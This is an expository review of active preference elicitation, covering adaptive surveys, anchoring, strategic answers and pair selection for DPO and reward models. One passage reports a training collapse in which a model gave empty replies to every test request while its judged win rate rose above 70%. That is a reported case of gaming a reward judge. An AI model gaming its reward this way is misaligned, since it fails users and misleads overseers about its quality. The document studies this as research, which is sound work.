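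1. People put together their ideal product, with a price for each feature.
2. They see similar products and decide which ones they would consider buying. They also name features that they must have or would never accept.
3. The products they would consider compete in a knockout tournament, in which people pick the best of a few products at a time.
4. People rate how likely they are to buy some of the products.

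In the study's most complete experiment, 422 people answered questions about food processors. The standard survey had 14 menus, each with three products and the option of buying none. For about half of the people, the survey answers could decide which product they would receive if they won a prize draw. Afterwards, everyone chose from new menus with a real prize at stake, and the researchers checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the choice. Averaged over three menus, they were right this often:

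| | Standard survey | Adaptive survey |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers had no consequences | 22.5% | 37.6% |
| Survey answers could decide the prize | 32.4% | 45.7% |

Guessing would have been right about 14% of the time. The adaptive survey improved predictions by 13 to 15 percentage points, somewhat more than real consequences did.

The adaptive survey also predicted choices better in two laboratory experiments, in which the answers to both surveys could decide a prize. It predicted 49% of people's choices among 16 pizza menus, compared with 22% for the standard survey. For PlayStation bundles, the figures were 57% and 49%.

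These people's choices almost certainly depart from the multinomial logit model the researchers fitted to both surveys, so the result shows that an adaptive survey can do better in practice even with an imperfect model.

But it doesn't show that choosing questions based on earlier answers caused the difference. The adaptive survey also asked people to describe their ideal food processor, which gave the researchers information that a series of fixed menus can't provide, and it took longer. Length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because when Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues refitted the standard survey with more and more of its menus, the later ones often didn't improve predictions and sometimes made them worse. The adaptive survey usually predicted best when the fit included every stage. The researchers think that the changes of format kept people from settling into a routine.

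People's answers may also have been better. They rated the adaptive survey more enjoyable. The fitted utilities were about 50% larger in scale, which could reflect more consistent choices or stronger preferences.

To isolate the effect of adaptation, a researcher could give a second group the same four stages, but with products chosen using someone else's answers rather than their own. The experiments on food processors, pizzas and PlayStation bundles had no such group. They also had no random questions. The standard survey used an optimised design, which makes the adaptive survey's better results more impressive but harder to compare with the results from simulations.

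### Do active questions recover utilities better?

The example of the careless person showed that the questions that give the best predictions don't always give the most accurate utilities. Studies of prediction therefore can't show whether active questions give a more accurate picture of what people value.

Researchers can directly measure how well a method recovers true utilities only with simulated people, whose utilities they set. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) gave 100 items random true values and compared several ways of estimating them from simulated answers. Each answer compared two items and could be a win for either or a tie. If the items had equal true values, all three outcomes were equally likely. The paper scored each method by the correlation between its estimates and the true values.

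Their baseline was a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs. The best alternative for all but very large numbers of comparisons was a version of the Swiss tournament, a format from chess in which each round matches players with similar scores. It selects pairs by the value of

P(A over B) × P(B over A)

which is highest when the model predicts a 50% chance for each item. The method stops when no informative pairs are left, which on average took fewer than 2,500 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 random pairs to overtake the result.

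Part of this advantage may come from how the two methods calculate scores, since the tournament doesn't end with a Bradley–Terry fit. Two other results from the same study better separate the effect of pairing from that of scoring. With about 550 comparisons, Elo ratings from random pairs were less accurate than the Bradley–Terry baseline, but Elo ratings from an ordinary Swiss tournament were more accurate. Both used the same scoring method, so the pairing made the difference. Pairing by score didn't always help, however, since a tournament that used random pairs in its first rounds also did worse than the baseline.

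The tournament's selection rule amounts to uncertainty sampling, which did poorly in several of the other experiments. It works better here because every item has its own utility, so comparing two closely matched items always gives some information about which has the higher utility. When utilities depend on shared features, a close match can be uninformative, as with the vinegar recipe and its paraphrase. The simulated people also had a single set of fixed values and, apart from the ties, followed a logistic rule, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the choice model is badly wrong.

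Keswani and colleagues also measured recovery as the distance between the estimated and true weights. For noisy answers and changing preferences, the results were similar to those for accuracy. The researchers reported only accuracy for people who used features missing from the model or followed if–then rules, which have no true weights to compare with the estimates.

Both of these recovery measures ignore the scale of the utilities. A correlation stays the same if every estimate is half its true size, and Keswani and colleagues rescaled both sets of weights before comparing them. Hauser and Toubia did compare absolute sizes in their conjoint simulations, and found that balanced questions inflated the partworths.

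With real people, researchers can at least check whether the two ways of asking lead to the same utilities. In the food processor experiment, they led to very different ones. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues calculated the highest price at which each person would still buy a given product, took the median, and averaged it over all possible products:

| | Standard survey | Adaptive survey |
|---|---|---|
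| Survey answers had no consequences | €370 | €193 |
| Survey answers could decide the prize | €357 | €169 |

A company that relied on the standard survey would conclude that people are willing to pay about twice as much as it would estimate from the adaptive survey. In Hauser and Toubia's data on laptop bags, the adaptive survey gave the higher estimate. The two adaptive surveys had little in common beyond adapting to answers, so there is no reason to expect adaptation itself to raise or lower estimates of what people will pay.

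Nobody observed the prices at which these people would have stopped buying, so the experiment can't show directly which figures are closer to the truth. Some indirect evidence supports the lower figures. The researchers asked a separate group of people to choose one of four food processors or buy none, again with a real prize at stake. Predictions from the adaptive surveys of the share of people choosing each option were off by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with about 15 for the standard surveys.

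## Can the questions themselves change the answers?

They can. A person may answer the same question differently depending on what came before it, how tired they are and what they think their answer will lead to. The usual analysis assumes instead that a person's answers to a question have the same distribution whenever it is asked. In the notation used earlier, the second answer has probability P(a₁ | q₁, u), which depends only on the second question and the person's utilities. If the first question and its answer also matter, the correct probability is P(a₁ | q₀, a₀, q₁, u).

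In active elicitation, people with different tastes see different questions, so the effects of those questions get mixed up with the differences in taste. The likelihood principle argument for ignoring how the questions were chosen doesn't solve this problem, because the answer probabilities left in the likelihood are wrong even though the selection probabilities still cancel.

### Values formed while answering

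People may not have a value in mind until someone asks for one. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, report six experiments in which arbitrary numbers strongly influenced people's first valuations of familiar products and simple experiences. In one, students said whether they would buy various goods at a price made from the last digits of their Social Security number, and then gave their own prices for the goods. According to *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, students with numbers in the bottom fifth priced a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, and those in the top fifth at $27.91.

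The students' later valuations were still orderly, because they took account of differences in quality and quantity. One student might price an ordinary bottle at $9 and a better one at $13, while another might price the same bottles at $28 and $40. Neither student has contradicted themselves, so a learner that looks for inconsistent answers will find nothing wrong. It also isn't clear which prices are true if neither student had a price in mind beforehand.

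In their paper on simulated moral choices, Keswani and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people's first few choices in an unfamiliar setting can be a poor guide to their later ones. An active learner relies on those first choices to decide what to ask next.

### Anchoring on the first price

The simplest active survey has two questions. Economists use it to value things that nobody sells, such as cleaner air. They ask whether a person would pay a certain price for an improvement, then ask about a higher price if the person said yes or a lower one if they said no. The second answer narrows the range of possible values if both answers reflect the same value. Cameron and Quiggin (1994), in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, found that the values behind the two answers were highly correlated but not identical,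 and that treating them as identical can severely distort the estimates.

Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, offered anchoring as one explanation. An unsure person may take the first price as a hint about what the improvement is worth. In their model, which Alberini, Veronesi and Cooper (2005) describe in *Detecting Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous-Choice Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the person compares the second price with

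(1 − γ) × original value + γ × first price

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the strength of the anchor. Take someone who values cleaner air at $60, with γ = 0.3. If the first price is $40, they say yes, their value drops to $54, and they turn down a second price of $55. If the first price is $100, they say no, their value rises to $72, and they accept a second price of $70. One survey places this person between $40 and $55 and the other between $70 and $100, and neither range contains $60.

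Most of the evidence from real surveys points to some anchoring. Burone and Leitner (2025) gave three groups different first prices in an online experiment on willingness to pay for health and found a sizeable effect. Chien, Huang and Shaw (2005), in *A general model of starting point bias*, found strong anchoring in a survey about air quality in Taiwan, where ignoring it led to serious underestimates of what people would pay. In contrast, *Revisiting money and labor for valuing environmental goods and services* (2020) reports that average payments seemed to rise with the starting price, but the differences were not statistically significant.

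A follow-up question can also change what people think they are buying. Alberini and colleagues mention focus-group evidence that people who accept the first price sometimes read a higher second price as a sign of government waste. People who refuse the first price may suspect that the lower one buys a reduced version of the programme. In a survey about the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, the follow-up question lowered the median amount people would pay.

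Anchoring is hard to distinguish from a wrong model of how values vary between people. Alberini and colleagues used simulated surveys to check a common test for anchoring, which looks for differences between groups first asked about different prices. The test often missed real anchoring. It also gave too many false positives when the researcher had assumed the wrong distribution of values. Some of the anchoring found in published studies may therefore result from an error in the model. This is less likely for Burone and Leitner's result, because they also found the effect with tests that don't assume a particular distribution.

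### How one anchored answer misleads a learner

With more than two questions, the learner's estimate and the person's value can pull each other towards the wrong figure. Suppose that every price, not just the first, pulls the person's current value 30% of the way towards it. The person starts with a value of $60. The learner starts at $35, raises the price after a yes and lowers it after a no, first by $20, then by $10, $5 and $2.50:

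| Price asked | Person's value when answering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | $60 | Yes |
| $55 | $52.50 | No |
| $45 | $53.25 | Yes |
| $50 | $50.78 | Yes |
| $52.50 | $50.54 | No |

The error starts with the second answer. Without the anchor, the person would have accepted $55 and the learner would have tried $65 next. Because the person refuses $55, the learner rules out higher values and tests only lower prices, which keep the person's value low. Its final estimate is between $50 and $52.50. All five answers fit that estimate perfectly, so the fit does not reveal the error.

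If the learner starts at $85 instead, the same person says no, then yes to $65, and ends up between $67.50 and $70.

In a static survey, everyone could answer questions about the same six prices, from $35 to $85 in steps of $10, in random order. People who see the high prices first will say yes too often, and people who see the low ones first will say yes too rarely. Because the order is unrelated to their tastes, the two errors largely cancel over many people, and the estimated average stays close to $60.

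Random order doesn't remove every effect of anchoring. If the prices average $100, they pull a typical value of $60 upwards, whatever order they appear in. Varying the first price can also leave errors in the estimates. In Herriges and Shogren's simulations, where the first prices averaged about the same as people's values, the estimated mean was right but the estimated differences between people were too small, because the anchors had drawn everyone towards the middle.

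An active survey can also vary its starting price. If half of the people in the example start at $35 and half at $85, the average of their estimates is $60. But each estimate is still wrong by about $9, which matters if the aim is to learn what a particular person wants.

### Answers meant to steer later questions

People who know that their answers determine the next question may have a reason to answer falsely. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) analyses this problem in economic experiments where participants know the rules and the researcher pays out one of their choices.

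Suppose the researcher wants to know how much someone values a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The researcher offers a certain $10 instead, then $20, and so on, and stops when the person takes the money. One of the questions asked, picked at random, then determines the payment. A person who cares only about average winnings values the coin flip at $50, so if they are honest they take the money at $60. They have then answered six questions, and their average payment is

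5/6 × $50 + 1/6 × $60 = $51.67

If the person pretends to prefer the coin flip until the offer reaches $100, they answer ten questions and receive $55 on average. The researcher concludes that they value the coin flip at $90 or more. If the researcher had asked all ten questions regardless of the answers, the person would have gained nothing by lying, because no answer could have led to a better offer.

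Researchers can sometimes correct for such exaggeration. Echenique and Prasad prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, where a person stops reveals their true value, since people who value the gamble more hold out longer. However, this correction assumes that people work out the most profitable lie, and that assumption is itself a choice model that could be wrong. They also describe a payment rule that depends only on the person's final decision. Under this rule, people do best by answering honestly, even when the researcher halves the range of possible values with each question.

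Their paper contains no experiment, but there is evidence that people change their behaviour based on what they think an algorithm will do with it. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. Everyone got randomly chosen songs. People who were told that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people told that it learned mainly from listening time. Behaviour also differed between people who expected personal recommendations at the end and people who didn't.

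Afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour in this way on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so they wouldn't get too many similar recommendations. In a choice model, this would count as a lack of interest. Someone paid to label a fixed list of pairs has less reason to adapt their behaviour, because their answers don't affect what they see next.

### The kidney allocation studies

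People also change their answers when they have nothing to gain. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions, one a day, with 60 comparisons in each, and six of the comparisons appeared in every session. For some of these six, people departed from their own majority choice 10–18% of the time according to the abstract, while the tables give about 10–14% for the controversial comparisons.

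These figures alone don't show that the response rule changed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person choosing between two options whose utilities differ by 1.8 picks the lower-utility option 14% of the time in every session. Someone who answered by coin flip in all ten sessions would depart from their own majority choice about 38% of the time. Answers were least stable for near-ties, as the model also predicts.

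A better test is whether people's weights on the patients' features shifted over time. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each session, the weights changed considerably for many people, and two models of the same person agreed on only about 80% of comparisons. But 60 answers are too few to estimate the weights exactly. Even for a perfectly consistent simulated person, the models agreed only 88% of the time. Limited data could explain more than half of the disagreement, and ordinary random errors could explain some of the rest.

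The samples were also small. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. The researchers included the six repeated comparisons twice in each session and randomised the order of the comparisons and of the patients' features. People changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

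This study provides clearer evidence of change over time. The more days passed between two sessions, the less the two models of a person agreed, which constant random error would not produce. The correlation was weak (−0.12), so the typical drift over two weeks was probably small. For the least consistent people, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the more questions they had answered since that session.

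In the groups that made up about half of the sample, people came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people may have become tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, or may have worked out what they thought. Their early answers are the better guide to their values if they were tired, and their later answers are better if they were forming a view. The choices don't show which explanation is right. The second is harder for an active learner to handle, because the learner has already used the early answers to choose the later questions. In the simulations described earlier, estimates based on active questions sometimes recovered poorly from a late change in preferences.

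### Harder questions, but perhaps fewer

Many active learners look for close calls, which are the questions people answered least consistently in the kidney studies. Response errors were also larger for balanced questions in Hauser and Toubia's data on laptop bags. A choice model can allow for this if people who are unsure are equally likely to give either answer, but they may not be. *Starting-point bias and respondent uncertainty in dichotomous choice contingent valuation surveys* concludes from the Exxon Valdez survey that uncertain people tended to say yes. If someone is unsure about every price between $50 and $70 and says yes to all of them, a learner that raises the price after each yes will settle on $70 rather than $60.

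On the other hand, an active survey may need fewer questions, so people have less time to get tired. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues list preventing fatigue among the advantages of adaptive designs. An active survey can also avoid menus with nothing a person would consider buying, which they note are common in static surveys. They add that participants tend to rush through standard surveys when their choices have no consequences.

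Their experiments test this imperfectly, because the adaptive survey was the longer one and its later choices were harder. Those later choices still tended to improve predictions, which suggests that people can stay attentive through a long adaptive survey if the products are relevant to them. It doesn't suggest that a shorter survey would have produced more consistent answers.

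## Does active selection help in training language models?

Active selection sometimes helps. In one 2026 study, models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 actively selected comparisons did better than models trained on 60,000 random ones. In another, active selection took about 20 times as long as random selection and brought no consistent improvement. The candidate answers came from 30 models of very different quality in the first study and from the model being trained in the second, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

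### What a developer can select

A developer can choose which requests to use, which answers to collect for each request, and which two answers to show an annotator. *CoAct* (2026) describes three common methods. The first picks the requests where the model's answers are hardest to predict. The second picks the pairs of answers where the predicted preference is closest to even. The third uses the first method to shorten the list of requests, then the second to pick pairs from those that remain.

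These are forms of uncertainty sampling, so they too can select prompts that are uncertain for reasons unrelated to what people prefer. A request for a poem, for example, has thousands of plausible answers, so the answer is hard to predict even if the model knows exactly what kind of poem people like.

The developer also decides when to collect comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts offline training, which uses comparisons collected once, with online training, which keeps collecting them as the model changes. Online training doesn't necessarily involve active selection, because the developer can pick pairs of the model's latest answers at random.

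### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, without indicating how reliable that score is. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) estimates the reliability with 20 small networks that share one large, frozen network. The frozen network turns an answer into a list of numbers, and each small network turns the list into a score. The average of the 20 scores is the estimated utility, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

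Two adjustments keep this measure meaningful. The Bradley–Terry model does not fix the zero point of utility, so two networks could agree on every difference in utility and still give very different scores. The training therefore pulls all scores towards zero. At first, it also keeps each small network close to its own random starting weights, because otherwise all 20 might settle on the same solution and make the scores appear certain.

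However, all 20 networks use the same choice model and the same features from the frozen network. If those features leave out something people care about, the networks can all give similar wrong scores.

Suppose the 20 networks give these ranges of plausible scores to four answers about the kettle:

| Answer | Plausible scores |
|---|---|
| Vinegar recipe | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Long explanation | 1.6 to 2.0 |
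| Vague tip | −1.8 to −0.2 |
| Garbled reply | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Selecting the most uncertain comparison pairs the tip with the garbled reply. Selecting to find the best answer pairs the recipe with the explanation, since only those two could be the best. Selecting for the largest plausible gap pairs the recipe with the garbled reply.

### Direct preference optimisation

Both of the 2026 studies train models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the assistant using the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula given earlier for the result of standard training, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(k × utility). Rearranging the formula gives the utility gap that the assistant's probabilities imply:

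u(A) − u(B) = (1/k) × [log(new P(A) / original P(A)) − log(new P(B) / original P(B))]

DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the assistant to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. If k is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implied gap is log 4, or 1.39, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people pick A 80% of the time. Before training starts, every implied gap is zero.

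### Selecting from 30 models' answers

Melikidze and colleagues took about 60,000 requests from UltraFeedback and collected answers from 30 models with half a billion to 671 billion parameters. For each request, a selection rule picked two answers and an AI judge, Qwen3 235B, decided which was better. After every 64 requests, they updated the 20 small networks with the new labels.

They then used each rule's dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter model in two ways. They fine-tuned it with DPO and tested it on mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general conversation. Separately, they turned it into a reward model and tested that on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The table shows the improvement over the starting scores, which were 0.506 on average for the four fine-tuning tests and 0.290 for RewardBench 2:

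| Answers compared | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | +0.037 | +0.295 |
| Two random answers | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four random answers, and one of the other three | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that could each be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| A reliably good answer and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | +0.016 | +0.230 |
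| One that could be the best and one that could be the worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after judging every answer (MaxMin) | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Answers from one large and one small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax, DTS, MaxMinLCB, DRTS and DeltaUCB use the uncertainty estimates. The first three did worse than random pairs for fine-tuning, while DRTS and DeltaUCB did much better. With either of those two, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat 60,000 random ones, which is the basis for the claim that active selection needs only a sixth of the annotations. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full original dataset.

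General conversation contributed a large part of the fine-tuning gains. Without it, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random pairs, so DRTS still has a clear advantage.

The advantage for reward models is less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection five times, the reward-model gain averaged 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the table's 0.278 for random pairs. The average fine-tuning gains also fell, to 0.114 and 0.101, but stayed well above those from random pairs.

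It's also unclear how much of the fine-tuning gain required active selection. DeltaQwen uses no labels or uncertainty estimates. It always compares the same two models and assumes that the larger one gave the better answer. It did slightly better than DRTS, but it was the worst rule for reward models and did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best rules with both. Active selection therefore seems useful mainly for finding large gaps in quality without relying on one pair of models or judging all 30 answers.

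### Why large gaps helped

The judge's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how differently the rules behaved:

| Rule | Average score of preferred answers | Average score of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Best of four | 4.75 | 3.81 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 |

DTS found excellent answers but compared them with others that were almost as good. InfoMax mostly picked answers from small, older models, and the quality of these answers was so erratic that their scores were hard to predict. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a large gap in quality between two answers gives a clearer training signal, because a comparison between two strong answers is more ambiguous.

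A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain this. If preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently and the assistant is flexible enough, DPO ends at

new probability ∝ original probability × (frequency among preferred answers / frequency among rejected answers)^k

With k = 1, an answer's weight doubles if it is twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones. If each kind of answer is equally common in both groups, the ratio is always 1 and the weights don't change. DTS came close to this because it put strong answers in both groups.

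However, Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred answers mattered more than the gap between preferred and rejected answers. On the conversation benchmark AlpacaEval 2, improving the preferred answers while keeping the gap about the same raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred answers identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

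The results from the 30 models suggest that the quality gap matters more. DRTS and the best-of-four rule found equally good preferred answers, but DRTS paired them with much worse ones and produced more than three times the fine-tuning gain. Both studies can be right if the gap needs to reach a certain size and widening it further adds little. Pan and colleagues expect this pattern, and their smallest gaps may already have been large enough. The studies measured quality on different scales, so their gaps can't be compared directly.

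### Selecting from a model's own answers

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in online DPO. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. At each step, the model wrote several answers to each request. The active method kept the requests with the least predictable answers, then picked the pairs of answers with the largest gap implied by the model's own probabilities. They compared this with picking pairs at random.

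The labels came from three reward models and three versions of GPT-5. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. For the largest model, with GPT-5 as the judge, the win rate was 54.7% with randomly selected pairs and 49.0% with actively selected ones.

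Active selection also took much longer, at 181 seconds per cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. It didn't reduce the number of comparisons needed here. If it had, the extra computing time could have been worthwhile when experts spend several minutes on each comparison.

Active selection helped most clearly by protecting against collapse, in which training destroys a model's general abilities. On the harmlessness task with the Beaver reward model as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard benchmarks when trained on random pairs and nothing when trained on actively selected ones. The loss with random pairs varied so much across the three runs that a single collapse could account for most of it. With DeBERTa as the judge, the average loss was 12.4 points with random pairs and 0.4 with actively selected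 ones.

In one collapse with Beaver, Gemma-2B gradually stopped answering. After 500 steps it gave empty replies to all 16 test requests, yet its win rate rose above 70%. The model had learned to get favorable judgments without doing the task, so a higher win rate doesn't always mean a better assistant.

Active selection didn't prevent every collapse. On the UltraFeedback requests, with Skywork, a third reward model, as the judge, Gemma-2B lost about 9 to 10 points on average with both active and random selection. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with actively selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

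### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways:

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | 30 models of very different sizes | The model in training |
| Basis for selection | Separate networks built on an existing reward model | The trained model's own probabilities |
| Selection of requests | None | Keeps those with the least predictable answers |
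| Main test | Benchmarks | Win rate against the starting model |

Whether active selection helps probably depends most on where the answers come from. Oh and colleagues' method also looked for large gaps between answers, but answers from one model tend to be of similar quality, so there may have been few large gaps to find. Melikidze and colleagues' experiment supports this. DRTS did substantially worse when they used only the 15 largest models, but using only the five largest and five smallest worked about as well as using all 30.

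The second difference is how the methods estimated quality. Melikidze and colleagues' networks used features from a strong reward model, which had already learned from other preference data. Their label count excludes that data. In Oh and colleagues' method, the implied gaps are all zero at the start of training, so they can't guide the choice of pairs. Later, a large gap means training has already moved the two answers' probabilities far apart. If the model has the order right, it learns very little from another label on that pair.

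Online training can work well with a separate estimate of uncertainty. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma models online with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty and a rule for choosing informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline training on 200,000. They extrapolate that a million labels would match a billion. But their method also kept updating both the language model and the reward model, and slightly raised every reward signal used in training, so a comparison with offline training doesn't show how much of the gain came from selecting informative pairs.

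### Selecting pairs for a reward model

Large gaps may be less useful if the goal is to predict which of two answers people prefer. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose asking about pairs for which the learner is least able to rule out either answer as the winner. They score each pair by

margin of error of the utility gap − size of the estimated gap

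Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair of answers and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A rule based only on uncertainty selects the first pair, even though its gap is at least 1 and the preferred answer is therefore already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule scores the first pair −1 and the second 0.3, so it selects the second.

Zhao and Jun's rule can save many questions. Suppose there are 100 pairs that each depend on a different feature, and the true gap is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. A rule designed to estimate every gap equally well needs a number of questions proportional to 100/0.1², or 10,000. Zhao and Jun's rule needs a number proportional to 100 + 1/0.1², or 200, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

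The proof assumes that the choice model is correct and that no pair is an exact tie. If people are equally likely to choose either answer when two answers are similar enough, the learner may never find a winner for such a pair and will keep querying it.

Zhao and Jun tested the rule with human choices from HH-RLHF. They used a frozen language model to turn answers into features and fitted a weighted sum of those features. Over 50 runs, their rule led to more accurate predictions on the test pairs, on average, than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other methods. D-optimal design did well early on and then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and later caught up.

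Real choices almost certainly don't follow the assumed choice model exactly, so this is evidence that active selection can help even when that model is imperfect. However, HH-RLHF leaves out the weakest preferences, which removes many of the near-ties that this rule could get stuck on. The test pairs also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how the result would carry over to other requests.

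Zhao and Jun then used the fitted utilities to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new requests. Two other reward models tended to give these picks higher scores than those from the other selection methods, although some of the differences could be due to chance. They didn't train a language model with their utilities, so they leave open how a more accurate reward model would affect the final assistant.

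Melikidze and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning and reward-model training can benefit from different data. InfoMax, which selects uncertain comparisons, was one of the worst rules for fine-tuning but did about as well as random selection for reward models. Selecting by uncertainty can also work poorly for comparing existing language models. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), picking the requests whose winner was least certain consistently did worse than picking requests uniformly at random.

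### When pair counts decide the direction of training

DPO adds another reason to care about which pairs a selection rule picks. Like other Bradley–Terry fits, it finds utilities that depend on the mix of pairs if the model is wrong. But DPO derives its utilities from the assistant's probabilities, which limits the utilities it can represent. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that because of this limit, the mix of pairs can determine whether training makes the assistant better or worse, even if people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited.

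In their example, answers A, B and C have utilities of 2, 3 and 1. The assistant starts by giving each answer a third of the time, for an average utility of 2. It has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

A: exp(θ), B: exp(−θ), C: 1

Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering θ does the reverse. The assistant can never make both A and B more likely relative to C, even though people prefer both to C.

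Comparisons between A and C favour A, so they push θ up. That makes B, the best answer, less likely. Comparisons between A and B favour B and push θ down, as do comparisons between B and C. The direction of training therefore depends on how often each pair occurs. With k = 1, the results are:

| Shares of A–B, B–C and A–C | θ | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.00 |
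| 90 / 5 / 5 | −0.49 | 19%, 50%, 31% | 2.20 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | −0.43 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 2.17 |
| 5 / 5 / 90 | 0.60 | 54%, 16%, 30% | 1.87 |

In the last row, training has halved how often the assistant gives the best answer. If the other two pairs are equally common, training lowers this rate once A–C comparisons make up more than about 65% of the data.

A separate reward model that can give each answer its own utility avoids the problem in this example, because it learns the gaps between 2, 3 and 1 from any of these mixes. Standard training with those utilities then sets θ to about −1, so the assistant gives B 66% of the time and has an average utility of 2.42. The assistant is still as limited as before, but the developer now looks for the best setting of θ instead of the one that best reproduces the choices.

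A selection rule that favours large gaps would mostly select the B–C pair, which pushes θ in the right direction. A rule that favours close calls would instead divide the questions between A–B and A–C, which push θ in opposite directions. This result is specific to the example, and a different limitation on the assistant could make the large-gap rule harmful.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a version of DPO that adds an adjustable number for each answer in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the utilities that the assistant can't represent, so it no longer distorts training. In tests with three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, AuxDPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO in all 12 comparisons. Both methods used the same pairs in each comparison, so these results don't show how strongly pair counts affect DPO in practice. A real language model has billions of adjustable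 numbers, and its limitations are harder to describe than those of a model with one.

### Reusing selected data for another model

An actively selected dataset becomes a fixed dataset for everyone else once its developer publishes it. Its pairs may have been informative for the original learner because that learner was uncertain about them, but another model may already predict those choices accurately or be uncertain about different ones.

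Melikidze and colleagues provide some evidence that selected data can be reused with a different model and with more than one training method. They selected data using features from a reward model in the Qwen family, then trained a model from the Llama family on it. The large-gap pairs worked well with DPO, IPO and SimPO.

This evidence is limited because every test started from the same Llama-based model. The researchers also tuned the selection settings separately for fine-tuning and for reward modelling, so the best results for the two uses may have come from different selections. DeltaQwen's pairs gave the highest fine-tuning score with DPO but the lowest reward-model score, so a dataset that suits one use can fail at another.

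Pair counts are another reason to be cautious. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the 5/5/90 dataset makes the limited assistant worse, but an assistant that could adjust all three probabilities separately would learn the correct utilities from the same data. A dataset that works for a flexible model can therefore make a more limited one worse, even if both are meant to serve the same people.

Oh and colleagues' pairs would be harder to reuse, because the model being trained wrote the answers and its current probabilities determined which pairs were selected. They didn't test whether these pairs would help a different model.

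### Labels from AI judges

Neither of the two main studies collected labels from people. Melikidze and colleagues' judge scored each answer and chose the higher-scoring one. Its choices can't form a cycle, because the scores are utilities that reproduce every choice. They are also unaffected by the fatigue, changes of mind and anchoring on earlier questions that can affect people's choices. In another test, this judge's choices matched people's 62.7% of the time, so the labels are only a rough substitute for human ones.

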